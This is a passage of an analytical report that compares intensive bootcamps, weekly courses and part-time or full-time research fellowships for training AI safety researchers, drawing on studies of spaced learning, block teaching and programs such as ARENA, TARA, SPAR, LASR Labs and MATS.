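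These results are weaker evidence against bootcamps than against single-day training, because they compared weekly sessions with a single day and even ARBOx lasts two weeks. ARENA participants who use their interpretability skills in the second week and again in the capstone project get spaced practice within the course. The results apply better to topics that get only a day or two, such as reinforcement learning at ARBOx.

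### When concentrated courses do as well or better

Research on language teaching has found different results. *Same hours, different time distribution* (Serrano and Muñoz, 2007) compared 110-hour English courses at the University of Barcelona. The most intensive course took five weeks at 25 hours a week. The others took 11 to 15 weeks at 8 to 10 hours a week, or seven months at 4 hours a week. All the courses used the same textbook and similar methods, but the classes had different teachers, and the researchers did not assign students at random.

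The 76 students who were present at every testing session took the same test after about 20 hours of teaching and again after about 85. Students in the two faster formats improved significantly in listening, reading and two grammar and vocabulary exercises. Those in the seven-month course improved significantly in only one of the exercises. Serrano and Muñoz took this as evidence for concentrating the hours.

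Their results do not support such a strong conclusion. When they compared the formats directly, they found no significant differences in final scores or improvement on any test. With only 22 students in the seven-month course, a modest gain can easily miss significance even if it is about as large as the gains elsewhere. They also didn't test anyone months later, when an advantage from spacing would be most likely to appear. The study does show that five weeks of intensive teaching did not visibly harm learning by the end of the course.

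Lapkin, Hart and Harley (1998), a Canadian study that they describe, found somewhat stronger results. It compared schoolchildren who had the same number of hours of French on different schedules. Children who had French for half of every day over ten weeks did better than those who had 40 minutes a day all year, especially in reading and writing. Children who had 80 minutes a day for five months also scored higher than the all-year group, but not significantly.

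Long sessions may help with languages because students have to combine vocabulary, grammar and listening, and a few hours a week may be too little to keep all of these in use. Programming is similar in that a participant training a model has to remember the library's functions, the shape of the data and the purpose of the experiment at the same time. This similarity is only suggestive, and a statistics course had the opposite result. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison by Budé and colleagues in which first-year college students covered the same content in either six months or eight weeks. Those in the six-month course understood the concepts better on tests during the course and right after it.

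### Concentration and the chance of finishing

A better schedule doesn't help people who drop out, so completion rates matter too. The best evidence on completion comes from Victoria University in Australia, which began teaching all first-year subjects in blocks in 2018. Students take one subject at a time for four weeks instead of several over a semester.

*Introducing block mode to first-year university students* (Loton, Stein and colleagues, 2022) compared the first students under the new system with those of the two previous years. Marks typically rose by more than 10, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Block teaching’ elevates marks by a grade, study finds*, and students at risk of doing poorly gained the most. Older and part-time students, who probably have most in common with people taking a course alongside a job, gained less. Satisfaction with the teaching rose slightly, but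 students were less likely to find the workload reasonable.

The Mitchell Institute, the university's own policy institute, reports in *41% reduction in student fail rates under innovative new university model* that overall pass rates rose from 77.6% to 86.8%. The share of students who did not pass therefore fell by 41%, from 22.4% to 13.2%. Students and teachers told the researchers that dealing with one subject at a time made studying more manageable and reduced anxiety.

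Along with the new timetable, the university set up a dedicated college for first-year students, according to *Impact of an Australian University's First Year Model and Block Mode Teaching* (Dempsey, 2023). It also taught the blocks in small, interactive classes. *Equity through complexity*, a summary by Australia's center for equity in higher education (NCSEHE), attributes the improvement partly to these other changes. The before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how much four-week blocks would achieve on their own.

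Higher marks at the end of a block do not show how much students remember later either. IOL's *Why block subjects might not be best for university student learning* makes this objection and cites the spacing effect. According to Student Voice AI, a company that sells software for analyzing student feedback, an August 2026 paper by Watt and colleagues extends the comparison to postgraduates and finds higher marks but lower satisfaction under block teaching.

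University students can study full-time with or without block teaching, so the blocks mainly reduce the number of subjects competing for their attention. A bootcamp also reduces distractions, by taking people away from their job or degree for a few weeks, but it increases the hours they spend on AI safety each week as well. The Australian results therefore support removing distractions more than they support long days.

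Longer programs may also lose more participants. In the 2008 memory experiment, more people failed to return when the delays were longer, although answering trivia questions online is a much smaller commitment than joining a course. Suppose that people who finish a weekly course remember 25% more a year later than people who finish a bootcamp, and that dropouts learn nothing. The weekly course then produces more lasting knowledge per person admitted only if its completion rate is more than 80% of the bootcamp's (1 ÷ 1.25). If 96% of participants complete the bootcamp, more than about 77% would have to complete the weekly course. A smaller advantage in memory would require a higher completion rate.

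### Short courses before a PhD

The study that seems most damaging to bootcamps followed 294 PhD students in the life sciences at 53 US institutions for two years. Of these, 48 had attended a bootcamp or a longer "bridge" program shortly before or after their first year. Such programs last two days to eight weeks and usually teach research skills. Feldon and colleagues counted the students' publications, surveyed them about their confidence and their place in the research community, and had experts score their research writing without knowing who had attended.

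The researchers made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a bootcamp and students who had not. A few differences were significant at first, all in favor of students who had not attended, but none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that people mistake the intensity of a course for its effectiveness, which would explain why participants rate bootcamps so highly.

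Students or their departments decided who attended, so the study was not an experiment. It could also have missed a moderate benefit, because with 48 people in one group and 246 in the other, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.44 standard deviations. The experts scored ten skills, but not programming, which was a target skill for 23 of the 48.

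Karen Word, writing for an organization that runs short courses in programming and data skills, raises further objections in a reply, *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017). She points out that the 48 students had attended programs with different aims. If one program improved writing and another improved statistics, averaging the results could hide both effects. She also argues that PhD students soon learn much of the same material in their ordinary courses, so those who did not attend may catch up.

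Her objection about catching up matters most for AI safety. The results suggest that a short course may leave no detectable advantage among people who all go on to receive years of training, but they are little evidence about someone who would otherwise have no teacher. Word accepts that spaced courses are better where they are possible, and defends short ones when instructors are scarce or learners cannot spare the time. In her organization's long-term survey of 530 people, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had been taught. Like ARENA's ratings, this figure is self-reported and has no comparison group.

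### Programming, research and what happens after a bootcamp

None of these experiments taught people to program or do research, and the spacing effect may be weaker for such complex work. Cepeda and colleagues describe an earlier review by Moss of 120 articles, which found that spacing helped in more than 80% of studies on verbal material and physical skills. Spacing helped in only a third of the studies on intellectual skills such as arithmetic, and half of them showed no effect. A review by Donovan and Radosevich found the largest effects for simple tasks and in less rigorous studies, although it left out many relevant articles.

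The findings therefore probably apply best to the parts of a bootcamp that depend on memory, such as technical terms, the steps of an algorithm and the commands of a programming library. Writing a working transformer is closer to the surgeons' task, because it combines knowledge with practice. None of the experiments tested anything like choosing a good research question. Researchers can also look up a command or ask an AI system, but they need to remember enough to know what to look for and to recognize a wrong answer.

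What people do after a bootcamp may matter more than how the bootcamp spaces its lessons. Someone who goes straight into a research fellowship has to recall and use the material again, as in a spaced review. A participant in ARENA's October 2026 round would learn about transformers between 12 and 16 October and could use them again 17 days later, in the capstone project from 2 November. If they then joined MATS on 19 January, another 74 days would have passed. That is longer than the best gaps in the 2008 experiment, but gaps that were too long did less harm there than gaps that were too short.

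Research gives fellows practice only in the skills it requires. A fellow who works on interpretability may never build another reinforcement learning agent and will probably forget how. If an AI agent writes most of the code, the fellow gets less practice at recalling the details, though they may still practice judging results.

People who return to an unrelated job after a bootcamp do not get this review automatically and would benefit most from a spaced course. They could instead arrange the review themselves, for example by repeating a few central exercises about four weeks later without looking at the solutions. That gap is close to the best one in the 2008 experiment for remembering material for a year, and the review would take a day or two rather than require a longer course.

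## Spreading a course or a project over months of part-time work

TARA covers about one day of the ARENA course each week. Participants meet in their home city on 14 Saturdays, study alone in between, and keep their job or continue their degree. This gives them a week to absorb each lesson, rather than the one night that ARENA's participants have.

### The first TARA cohort

TARA first ran in Sydney and Melbourne, from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Gardner-Challis and Castaing (2025) report in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* that 46 people applied and the organizers chose 21 from their written applications, without interviews. Participants met each Saturday from 9:30am to 5pm, starting with an hour's lecture. They programmed in pairs, with a new partner every week, and one teaching assistant supported both cities remotely.

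The cohort spent three Saturdays on the foundations, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on a project. The organizers left out reinforcement learning for lack of time. ARENA's five weeks contain 25 days, so the full curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays. Several participants asked for reinforcement learning, and TARA listed it among the topics when advertising its first 2026 round.

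Of the 21 participants, 19 (90%) completed the program, which required attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and finishing a project. Each participant paid an A$150 bond, and those who completed the program got A$165 back. The bond may have helped, but without a comparison group that paid no bond, its effect can't be separated from that of the participants' own motivation.

TARA's 90% completion rate is above the 77% that a weekly course needed in the previous section's example, which assumed that its graduates would remember 25% more. However, TARA defines completion fairly loosely. A participant could miss four Saturdays, or 30 hours of teaching, and still complete the program, whereas ARENA's participants in spring 2025 rarely missed a day.

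A longer course would probably lose more people. If participants had continued to drop out at the same rate for 25 weeks, about 84% would have finished:

(19 ÷ 21)^(25 ÷ 14) = 0.84

In a cohort of 21, that is 17 or 18 people instead of 19. The loss would be smaller if most people who quit do so early, and larger if fatigue builds up or people's circumstances change.

The graduates put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. The gap between 41.8% and 90% suggests that the Saturdays and the other participants kept many people going. However, the 41.8% is for finishing all of ARENA, and TARA covered less than half of ARENA's days. People who have just finished a course they liked may also underestimate how well they would have done without it.

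Of TARA's 19 graduates, seven (37%) thought 14 weeks was about right, seven (37%) a little too long, and five (26%) a little too short. Gardner-Challis and Castaing conclude that 14 weeks was a good length, since the complaints roughly balance. But only four of 110 ARENA participants called their five weeks too long, so TARA's length seems to have bothered people more, even though the program took fewer hours. A weekly course takes up many weekends, and participants mind that whatever the total number of hours.

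In weekly surveys, participants were moderately to very confident that they could explain most weeks' concepts to a newcomer. They were least confident about the eighth week, on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Some felt that a mismatch in skill with their partner had held them back. A bad match may matter more at TARA than at ARENA, because a pair that works badly together loses a whole week's session. The organizers thought that set times to work together during the week would help people keep up with the material.

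### Larger rounds in 2026

TARA grew quickly after the first cohort. By the time Kyriacos, its founder, advertised nine remaining places for the first round of 2026 in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, it had accepted about 75 participants across six cities: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. The course ran on Saturdays from 14 March to 13 June, after an icebreaker a week earlier. TARA planned for each teaching assistant to support about 26 people in two cities, up from 21 people in 2025. It aimed to run its second 2026 round in up to 12 cities, including Delhi, Taipei and Auckland.

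Satisfaction with TARA has remained high, with a slight decline. The 2025 cohort rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.43 out of 10 on average, and all of them were very or extremely satisfied with its management. In mid-2026, TARA reported results to date of 90% for likelihood to recommend and 95% for satisfaction with management. If these figures combine all cohorts, the 2026 participants must have been a little less satisfied than the figures suggest.

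TARA also reports that 91% of participants are more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. The trend is hard to judge because in the original survey, 15 of the 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to pursue such a career, but TARA later gave 89% for the same cohort. These results do not include a completion rate for 2026, which would be the best test of whether the format still works with more cities and less contact with the organizers.

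### How many hours a weekly course takes

TARA's participants reported studying for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes between Saturdays in the 11 taught weeks. Together with the Saturdays, that comes to about 120 hours:

11 × 7.5 + 11 × 3.42 = 82.5 + 37.6 = 120.1 hours

TARA's participants covered roughly 11 days of the ARENA curriculum in about 120 hours. In London, those 11 days run from 10am to 6pm and take 88 hours, so TARA's participants spent about 36% more time on the same material.

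This doesn't prove that part-time study is less efficient, because TARA's figure includes study at home while ARENA's leaves out preparation and evening work. But ARENA's participants would have to study for nearly three hours every evening to reach TARA's total, so extra work probably explains only part of the difference. Breaks don't explain it either, since subtracting an hour for lunch from every day leaves 109 hours at TARA and 77 at ARENA, a slightly larger gap in percentage terms.

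The participants also differ, as ARENA is far more selective than TARA, which admitted nearly half of its applicants in 2025 and targets people at an earlier stage. Slower learners would need more hours on any schedule. TARA's participants may also have done more of the exercises, because they had a week to return to a notebook that ARENA's participants in London had to leave after a day. If so, some of the extra hours went into learning more, and the week's gap may have helped them remember it. The study times are also participants' own estimates and varied from person to person and week to week.

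For someone deciding whether to apply, the weekly load matters more than the comparison with London. In the taught weeks, participants spent about 11 hours a week on the course (7.5 on Saturday and 3.4 of reported study), on top of a job or degree. The 14 Saturdays add up to 105 hours, and the reported study brings the total to 143, not counting any weekday work on the project. A typical participant with a 40-hour job therefore worked 51 hours a week for about three months.

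### Five remote weeks and one week on site

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp (FAEB), which ran in summer 2025, tried to combine the flexibility of remote study with the benefits of meeting in person. Participants worked through ARENA's material at home for five weeks and then spent a week on projects at Aalto University. About half studied full-time and covered all the material. The others studied part-time, and the teacher met each of them to choose the parts that would help them most.

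The organizers hesitated to offer a part-time track because the material is demanding, but later called offering it entirely the right choice. Without it, they would have missed some very talented and motivated people. About 80 people applied, and all 13 who received an offer accepted. The organizers aimed to lose no more than a third of participants, a rate that people with experience of similar programs considered respectable, and met that target with a final cohort of 12, by their count.

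Working together remotely was difficult. The organizers encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but people paired up only a few times in five weeks. Participants were up to 16 time zones apart and moved through the material at different speeds. The organizers also blamed themselves for not arranging social activities at the start, which meant people hardly knew each other. The teacher was online for three or four hours a day, and participants got a lot of help from language models instead.

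A flexible schedule can cause these problems. Pairs at ARENA and TARA work on the same exercises at the same time, so partners are always available. FAEB let everyone choose their own hours and pace, which made it harder to find someone who was both awake and at the same point in the course. Part-time study alone does not make partners hard to find, since TARA's participants also have jobs and still pair up every Saturday.

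After every five-day block, FAEB set aside a day for catching up and group discussion. The teacher also checked on people individually and found several of them very stressed. Reassuring them was often enough, but sometimes the teacher cut part of the agreed workload so the person could continue. A remote program can adapt this way more easily than one where everyone has to stay together, but the teacher has to notice who is struggling.

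The final week produced ten project presentations. Most participants worked alone and only three pairs formed, even though the organizers had recommended working in groups. Some participants said afterwards they would have preferred company. The week also left little room for mishaps, since a lost night is a fifth of a five-day project but would hardly matter in one that lasts three months. The prepaid computing budget ran out before the fourth day, and several people lost experiments running overnight. They recovered most of the work by running experiments in parallel on additional machines.

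### Part-time research programs

Part-time research programs take about as many hours a week as TARA, but participants spend them on an original project. SPAR is the largest such program in AI safety. AI Safety Camp is an older, volunteer-friendly alternative in which a project lead proposes an idea and recruits a small online team. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the camp required leads in the January to April 2026 round to commit at least 10 hours a week and offered no stipends. It also expects other team members to work 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings.

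*Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort* advertised unpaid policy research in small remote teams. CHIRP, a program in Cambridge, England, covers a wider range of subjects, including projects on AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare.

| Program | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 13 | 5 to 20 | 65 to 260 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
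| Arcadia Impact taskforce | 12 | 8 | 96 |
| CHIRP | 8 | 5 to 10 | 40 to 80 |

CHIRP says its projects last eight weeks, but the published dates of its research phase cover only five, which would reduce the total to between 25 and 50 hours. Its teams write a 3,000-word report, a modest goal that suits the time available.

A team of four at AI Safety Camp works 520 hours (4 × 130), the same as one full-time participant at LASR Labs. The team will probably get less done, because each member has to learn the background, and the four have to agree on a plan and keep each other informed. But they also bring four sets of skills, which can make up for the lost time if the project needs them.

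### How 5, 10 or 20 hours a week changes a project

Some tasks in a research project take the same time however many hours people put in, so they use up a larger share of a part-time week. Participants have to prepare for and attend the weekly meeting, and whenever they return after a few days away, they need to remember what they were doing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the weekly meeting and its preparation take an hour and a half, and every working session starts with half an hour of finding one's place:

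| Hours a week | Sessions | Meeting and preparation | Restarting | Left for the project | Over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 (50%) | 32.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 (70%) | 91 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 16 (80%) | 208 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 36 (90%) | 468 |

Going from 5 to 10 hours a week nearly triples the time left for the project, from 2.5 hours to 7. Going from 10 to 20 slightly more than doubles it, multiplying it by 2.3. Someone with 5 hours can lose less time by working in a single session, which would leave 3 hours for the project instead of 2.5. They could also end every session by writing down what to do next.

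Meetings take up a larger share of working time for part-time teams. If four people each work 5 hours a week, a one-hour meeting uses 20% of the team's weekly hours (4 ÷ 20), compared with 5% if they each work 20 (4 ÷ 80). Teams with few hours therefore need small groups, short meetings or tasks that people can do without waiting for one another.

With an hour of mentoring a week, a mentee who works 5 hours a week gets an hour of advice for every 5 hours of work, compared with one for every 40 for a full-time fellow. The part-time mentee can therefore spend less time working in the wrong direction before someone notices. They also lose fewer working hours while waiting for an answer, since they would have spent most of the week on other things. But a mentee who works only on Saturdays and gets stuck in the morning may lose the whole day, and can't use the answer until the following Saturday.

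This advantage depends on mentors being available. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for SPAR, gives their commitment as 2 to 10 hours a week. Mentors contributed much less in earlier editions of AI Safety Camp. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors, describes projects of about a hundred hours in which most mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. It also reports that participants expected to prefer working remotely, although they had not tried both remote and in-person work.

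CHIRP requires teams to submit written work to their mentor before every weekly meeting. At 5 hours a week, this takes time away from the research, but the notes also record where the team stopped, which makes it easier to start again.

Part-time work is best suited to projects with long experiments. If each experiment takes three days to run and its result determines the next one, a person with 65 hours who works full-time finishes in about eight working days, which is enough for three experiments in a row. A person who spreads the same hours over 13 weeks can start one experiment a week and have its result by the next week, and so run 12 or 13. They also have three months to read, talk to people and notice a flaw in the plan. The part-time advantage disappears if the experiments take minutes, because the full-time researcher can then run dozens while the details are still fresh.

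Teams also have to cope with members who contribute different amounts of time. At SPAR, a project's members can contribute from 5 to 100 hours a week combined. CHIRP has found that the most successful teams tend to include people who can work up to 10 hours a week, twice its minimum. Extra time probably helps, but people also give more time to a good project that excites them, so the extra hours may partly be a result of success.

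If one member of a team works 10 hours and two others work 5 each, the first does half the work and usually knows the most about it. The others then depend on that person for explanations, which take time away from the project. A team can limit this by giving the members with the least time separate tasks with clear endpoints, such as reviewing earlier papers or checking a dataset.

### What part-time projects have produced

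SPAR makes the strongest claim about results. According to its *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, and some work has appeared at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. This suggests that a few hours a week can be enough to contribute to research papers.

SPAR's claim does not show that mentees can produce a paper in three months of part-time work. SPAR offers an optional continuation, and many mentors and mentees keep working together after the program ends, so some of the papers must have taken longer. SPAR also counts projects rather than people. Over 13 weeks, a project with 100 hours of work a week receives 1,300 hours and one with 5 hours a week receives 65, but each counts once. SPAR gives no completion rate alongside the claim, so it is unclear how many mentees leave before the end.

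*Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC*, the organizers' retrospective on the program's first round at Berkeley in spring 2023, describes 38 participants working with 12 mentors. The organizers did little to oversee projects during the middle of the semester, which saved them time but made it harder to notice which ones were going off track. SPAR has since made a midterm and a final report mandatory, and the midterm report gives people a reason to review the project while half the time is left.

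AI Safety Camp lists about 50 research outputs from past editions, many of them blog posts. A critic pointed out that only two of the papers the camp had listed in a funding appeal were from 2022 or later, one in a lesser-known journal and one at a conference workshop. The camp's coordinator replied that the camp helps newcomers learn by doing and find out whether research suits them, and does not try to get papers into selective venues. If that is the aim, papers are a poor measure of the camp's success, and there is no obvious replacement.

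The same exchange includes a rare estimate of the hours spent on a part-time project. The critic assumed that one team's post on "soft optimization" (getting an AI system to pursue a goal less than maximally) had taken 24 person-weeks, with four people working half-time for 12 weeks. A member of the team thought 12 to 15 person-weeks was more accurate and remembered working about 10 hours a week. If all four did the same, the total would be 480 hours, or 12 person-weeks.

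The critic had spent nine person-weeks on a related post and considered it somewhat better than the part-time project, which took at least a third more work by the team member's figures. This is one person's comparison with their own work, and the team were beginners who spent much of their time learning the subject. But the team member said that working part-time had been difficult and that people should take this into account when judging the camp's research.

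Many participants benefited mainly from something other than the research itself. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, written after interviews, attributes 35% of the camp's value to testing whether people were suited to the work, 30% to showing others what they could do, and 15% to the research. These percentages are rough impressions, but the camp's coordinator agreed with them for the first five editions. Some participants found out that alignment research was not for them, which the piece counts as a success.

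Part-time work is a good way to test whether research suits someone because a wrong guess does little harm. A person who decides against research after 130 hours at AI Safety Camp still has their job, while someone who quit for a full-time fellowship may not. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a participant from the 2021–22 edition said the camp was less valuable than MATS, as they expected of a part-time online program, but had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety.

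## How much research can be finished in a fixed number of weeks

A full-time fellowship ends on a fixed day, whether or not the research is ready. How much fellows finish by then depends on how quickly they settle on a question and how much goes wrong afterwards. It also depends on what counts as finished, since a talk about early results takes far less time than a paper that reviewers accept.

### From a question to a submitted paper

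An empirical project usually starts with choosing a question. The researchers read earlier work to find an open question and decide what evidence would settle it. They then set up a model and data on rented hardware and write the code for a first experiment. They run a small version to see whether the idea deserves more time. If it does, they run the main experiments, where they test the idea on more models and data, compare it with other methods and repeat the tests often enough to rule out luck. Then they write and submit the paper.

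Few projects go through these stages once, in order. A team may have to choose a new question after a disappointing first result, and people often notice while writing that they have left out an obvious comparison. The code and the reading may still be useful, but the team has fewer weeks left for the next attempt.

Conference deadlines also affect the last stage. In 2024, researchers at MATS could submit papers to NeurIPS until 22 May and to an interpretability workshop at ICML until 29 May. If NeurIPS sets a similar date in 2027, a LASR team that finishes on 9 April will have six more weeks to improve its paper. A team that finishes on 16 October 2026 would wait about seven months for the same deadline. It could instead submit to another conference or publish a preprint, a paper put online without waiting for peer review. Preprints have no deadline, so a program can require one at any time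 of year.

### What fits into one week

A capstone week at ARENA has about 30 working hours. This is enough to replicate one result from a paper, preferably one that comes with code and uses a small model, and then change one thing, such as the data. Participants take their question from the paper and can reuse code from earlier in the course, so they may have first results within a day or two. That leaves time for a short write-up or talk.

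A fixed number of weeks doesn't leave much time for the main experiments. If one training run takes seven hours, ten repetitions take 70 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), or nearly three days. Participants can run the repetitions side by side on more GPUs, but only once they know they have the right experiment. They also don't have time to abandon a bad question and start again, so they are better off with a question that somebody has already shown can be answered.

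Short projects can still show who is good at research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, uses them to choose his fellows. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a 2025 listing, applicants started with a research task of 12 to 20 hours. About 32 people then joined a five-week online exploration phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a research sprint. Nanda chose about eight of them for the twelve-week program, based mainly on the sprint.

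In one round, he also helped eight to ten people who had not advanced write papers based on their sprint projects. A sprint can therefore produce the core of a paper, although these participants presumably did much of the remaining work afterwards and had an unusually experienced mentor.

### How LASR Labs and MATS use their weeks

At LASR Labs, participants spend week 0 choosing from a shortlist of projects, and staff then form teams based on participants' preferences. LASR Labs acknowledges that learning to recognize promising projects often takes many years. Participants can choose in a week because someone else has already narrowed the options.

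A team's paper can be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, and they usually accept work at an earlier stage. A team of three or four working on a paper for the remaining twelve weeks can put 36 to 48 person-weeks into it. The team can divide the experiments and the writing, but adding people does not make a training run faster.

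Most MATS fellows work on their own project, so each project gets 12 person-weeks over the twelve-week program, a quarter to a third of what a LASR paper gets. According to MATS (2026), fellows usually develop the project with their mentor in the early weeks and refine the question and methods as they go. If they submit their research plan halfway through, they have about six weeks to carry it out before presenting a poster at the symposium. A poster suits this schedule because it needs only one clear result and the fellow can answer questions in person. A paper would have to address reviewers' objections in advance, which usually requires more experiments.

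MATS can leave the paper for later because most fellows continue into an extension. To get one, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also assess their plan and poster blind. MATS reports that about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts succeeded and that the extension usually begins two weeks after the main program.

By MATS's estimate, the extension makes up about 60% of the time that fellows spend in the program overall. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If 75% of fellows take 26 more weeks, the average extension is 19.5 weeks, and the share is 62%:

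19.5 ÷ (12 + 19.5) = 0.62

A MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension has 38 weeks for research, nearly three times as long as a LASR team. LASR participants therefore practice taking a paper to submission in three months, while MATS fellows get more practice at finding a question and may not submit a paper until the extension.

### Two illustrative models

Two simple models show how much a few extra weeks could matter. They use invented numbers because the programs report what fellows produced but not how long each project took.

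In the first model, choosing a question, setting up and writing take six weeks in total, regardless of the program's length:

weeks for experiments = length − 6

A ten-week program leaves four weeks for experiments and a thirteen-week program leaves seven. The second program is 30% longer but has 75% more time for experiments (7 ÷ 4 = 1.75), because starting and writing up take six weeks in both. That time isn't completely fixed in practice, since people with less time read less and write shorter papers.

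The second model assumes that projects vary in how long they take. Half of them finish within 14 weeks, and the completion times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This is a reasonable shape for research projects because a few take very much longer than expected, but none can take less than no time at all. The share of projects finished by week t is:

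share finished = Φ(ln(t ÷ 14) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much completion times vary. With σ = 0.5, about two thirds of projects take between 8.5 and 23 weeks. The table gives the results of both models:

| Length in weeks | Weeks for experiments (first model) | Projects finished (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25% |
| 12 | 6 | 38% |
| 13 | 7 | 44% |
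| 17 | 11 | 65% |
| 26 | 20 | 89% |

In the second model, going from 10 to 13 weeks raises the share of finished projects by 19 percentage points, or about 6 points for each extra week. Going from 13 to 26 weeks adds another 45 points, but only about 3.5 for each extra week. An extra week adds the most at around week 11, which is within the usual range of fellowship lengths.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed median project length. If the median were 10 weeks, 50% of projects would finish in a ten-week program and 70% in a thirteen-week program. If it were 20 weeks, only 8% and 19% would. An organizer therefore can't use the 14-week median to predict what share of fellows will finish. The estimates more reliably show that a few weeks make a large difference when the program is about as long as a typical project.

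### Why a fixed length favors predictable projects

The second model treats the length of a project as a matter of chance, but fellows and mentors know the deadline and choose projects to fit it. The researcher who interviewed AI Safety Camp's participants argued that this affects the kind of project they choose as well as its size. A short program requires easier projects, which people can find in almost any area of the field. A fixed length also requires projects whose duration is predictable. This favors projects that resemble engineering over conceptual work, in which people try to clarify a problem and may spend weeks without making progress.

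The same researcher doubted that closer supervision would help much. They thought a mentor could steer people towards projects that fit the time available, but that mentors' ideas may also take an unpredictable amount of time.

The camp's coordinator thought this doubt was probably right. At least half of the teams in the edition then under way had ended up exploring different angles from the ones their mentors had planned. The coordinator did not dispute the main argument, but treated length as something the camp could change. The online edition then lasted about five months, including onboarding and final presentations, and the next in-person edition was due to last two months. If later editions specialized in less explored areas, where the value of projects varies more, the coordinator expected to increase their length, weekly hours or both.

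The lognormal model can make the argument more precise. Suppose a program lasts 13 weeks and projects differ in both their median duration and their predictability. The chances of finishing in time are:

| Project | Median of 10 weeks | Median of 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable (σ = 0.25) | 85% | 20% |
| Unpredictable (σ = 0.75) | 64% | 39% |

Predictability raises the chance of finishing a project that normally fits into the program, but lowers it for a project that normally takes longer, because a predictable project is unlikely to go much faster than usual. A short, predictable project is still the best choice for someone who needs a finished paper, because it has the highest chance of being finished.

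That choice may not be best for the field. If both projects normally take ten weeks, the unpredictable one has the higher expected value as long as its result would be worth at least a third more (85 ÷ 64 = 1.33). But a fellow who wants to apply for jobs in the spring bears most of the risk of having nothing to show, so they may sensibly turn down the unpredictable project.

An extension reduces this pressure. With 38 weeks instead of 13, the chance of finishing the unpredictable 16-week project rises from 39% to 88%. Some pressure remains because MATS fellows have to apply for the extension with what they have achieved in the first twelve weeks, but they only need to show promise by then, which is easier than finishing a paper.

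### What fellows have finished in three months

LASR Labs has the clearest publication record of the three-month programs, because it requires every team to submit a paper. The results for 2023 and 2024 come from Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs*, and those for spring 2025 from a later announcement by LASR Labs:

| Cohort | Teams or papers accepted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 of 5 teams | NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference |
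| 2024 | 5 of 5 papers | NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | 50% of papers | NeurIPS conference |

The perfect record in 2024 is entirely for workshop papers, which reviewers usually hold to a lower standard than conference papers, so the 50% in 2025 is arguably the better result. LASR also counts three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of which the organizers selected for a talk. If all three came from the spring cohort, that cohort wrote six papers.

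These numbers are small, and chance plays a large part in acceptance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second review. A cohort with three successes out of six could easily have had one or five.

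The record shows that a team of three or four beginners, with a good supervisor and a prepared question, can often produce publishable work from a three-month program. It does not show what one person could do in the same time, or how much work the teams did after the program ended, since authors can keep improving a paper until the deadline and again after the reviews.

The 2024 PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship gives some idea of how much one researcher can finish in a few months, because most of its projects were individual. PIBBSS pairs researchers from other fields, typically with a PhD or more, with AI safety mentors. The 2024 fellowship ran from June to September and had twelve fellows, one of them part-time. PIBBSS lists a presentation for eleven of them, but a full paper for only one. Another fellow had a short version of their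 paper accepted at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and three others had written blog posts or published work in progress. Several projects were still heading towards publication.

Six of the eight mentors who answered nevertheless rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. Three months therefore seems long enough for an individual researcher to get a result they can present, but often too short to finish a paper. PIBBSS did not require a paper, though, and one fellow was a journalist preparing for future reporting, so the comparison with LASR is only rough.

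The PIBBSS projects partly support the argument about predictability. A conceptual study of what drives goal-directed thinking was published as work in progress, as the argument would suggest. But the one full paper was also theoretical. It developed a mathematical framework for describing causes at different levels of detail, and PIBBSS praised how polished it had become in a short time. Theoretical work can evidently fit into three months, at least when the researcher has a well-defined mathematical problem to work out.

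### What fellows add in four to six more months

The best evidence on what happens after a ten-week program comes from a four-month MATS extension, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Of the 50 fellows who applied, MATS accepted 36. Almost all of them continued because they were excited about their research. They felt they had only just built momentum, and they generally thought they were far from results strong enough to publish.

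In the MATS retrospective, fellows say the main program was for finding their way into the field and starting projects, and the extension was for finishing experiments and writing papers. Many thought they produced work that outsiders could evaluate only in the extension. Fellows also had fewer events and commitments during the extension, so they may have had more research time per week than in the main program.

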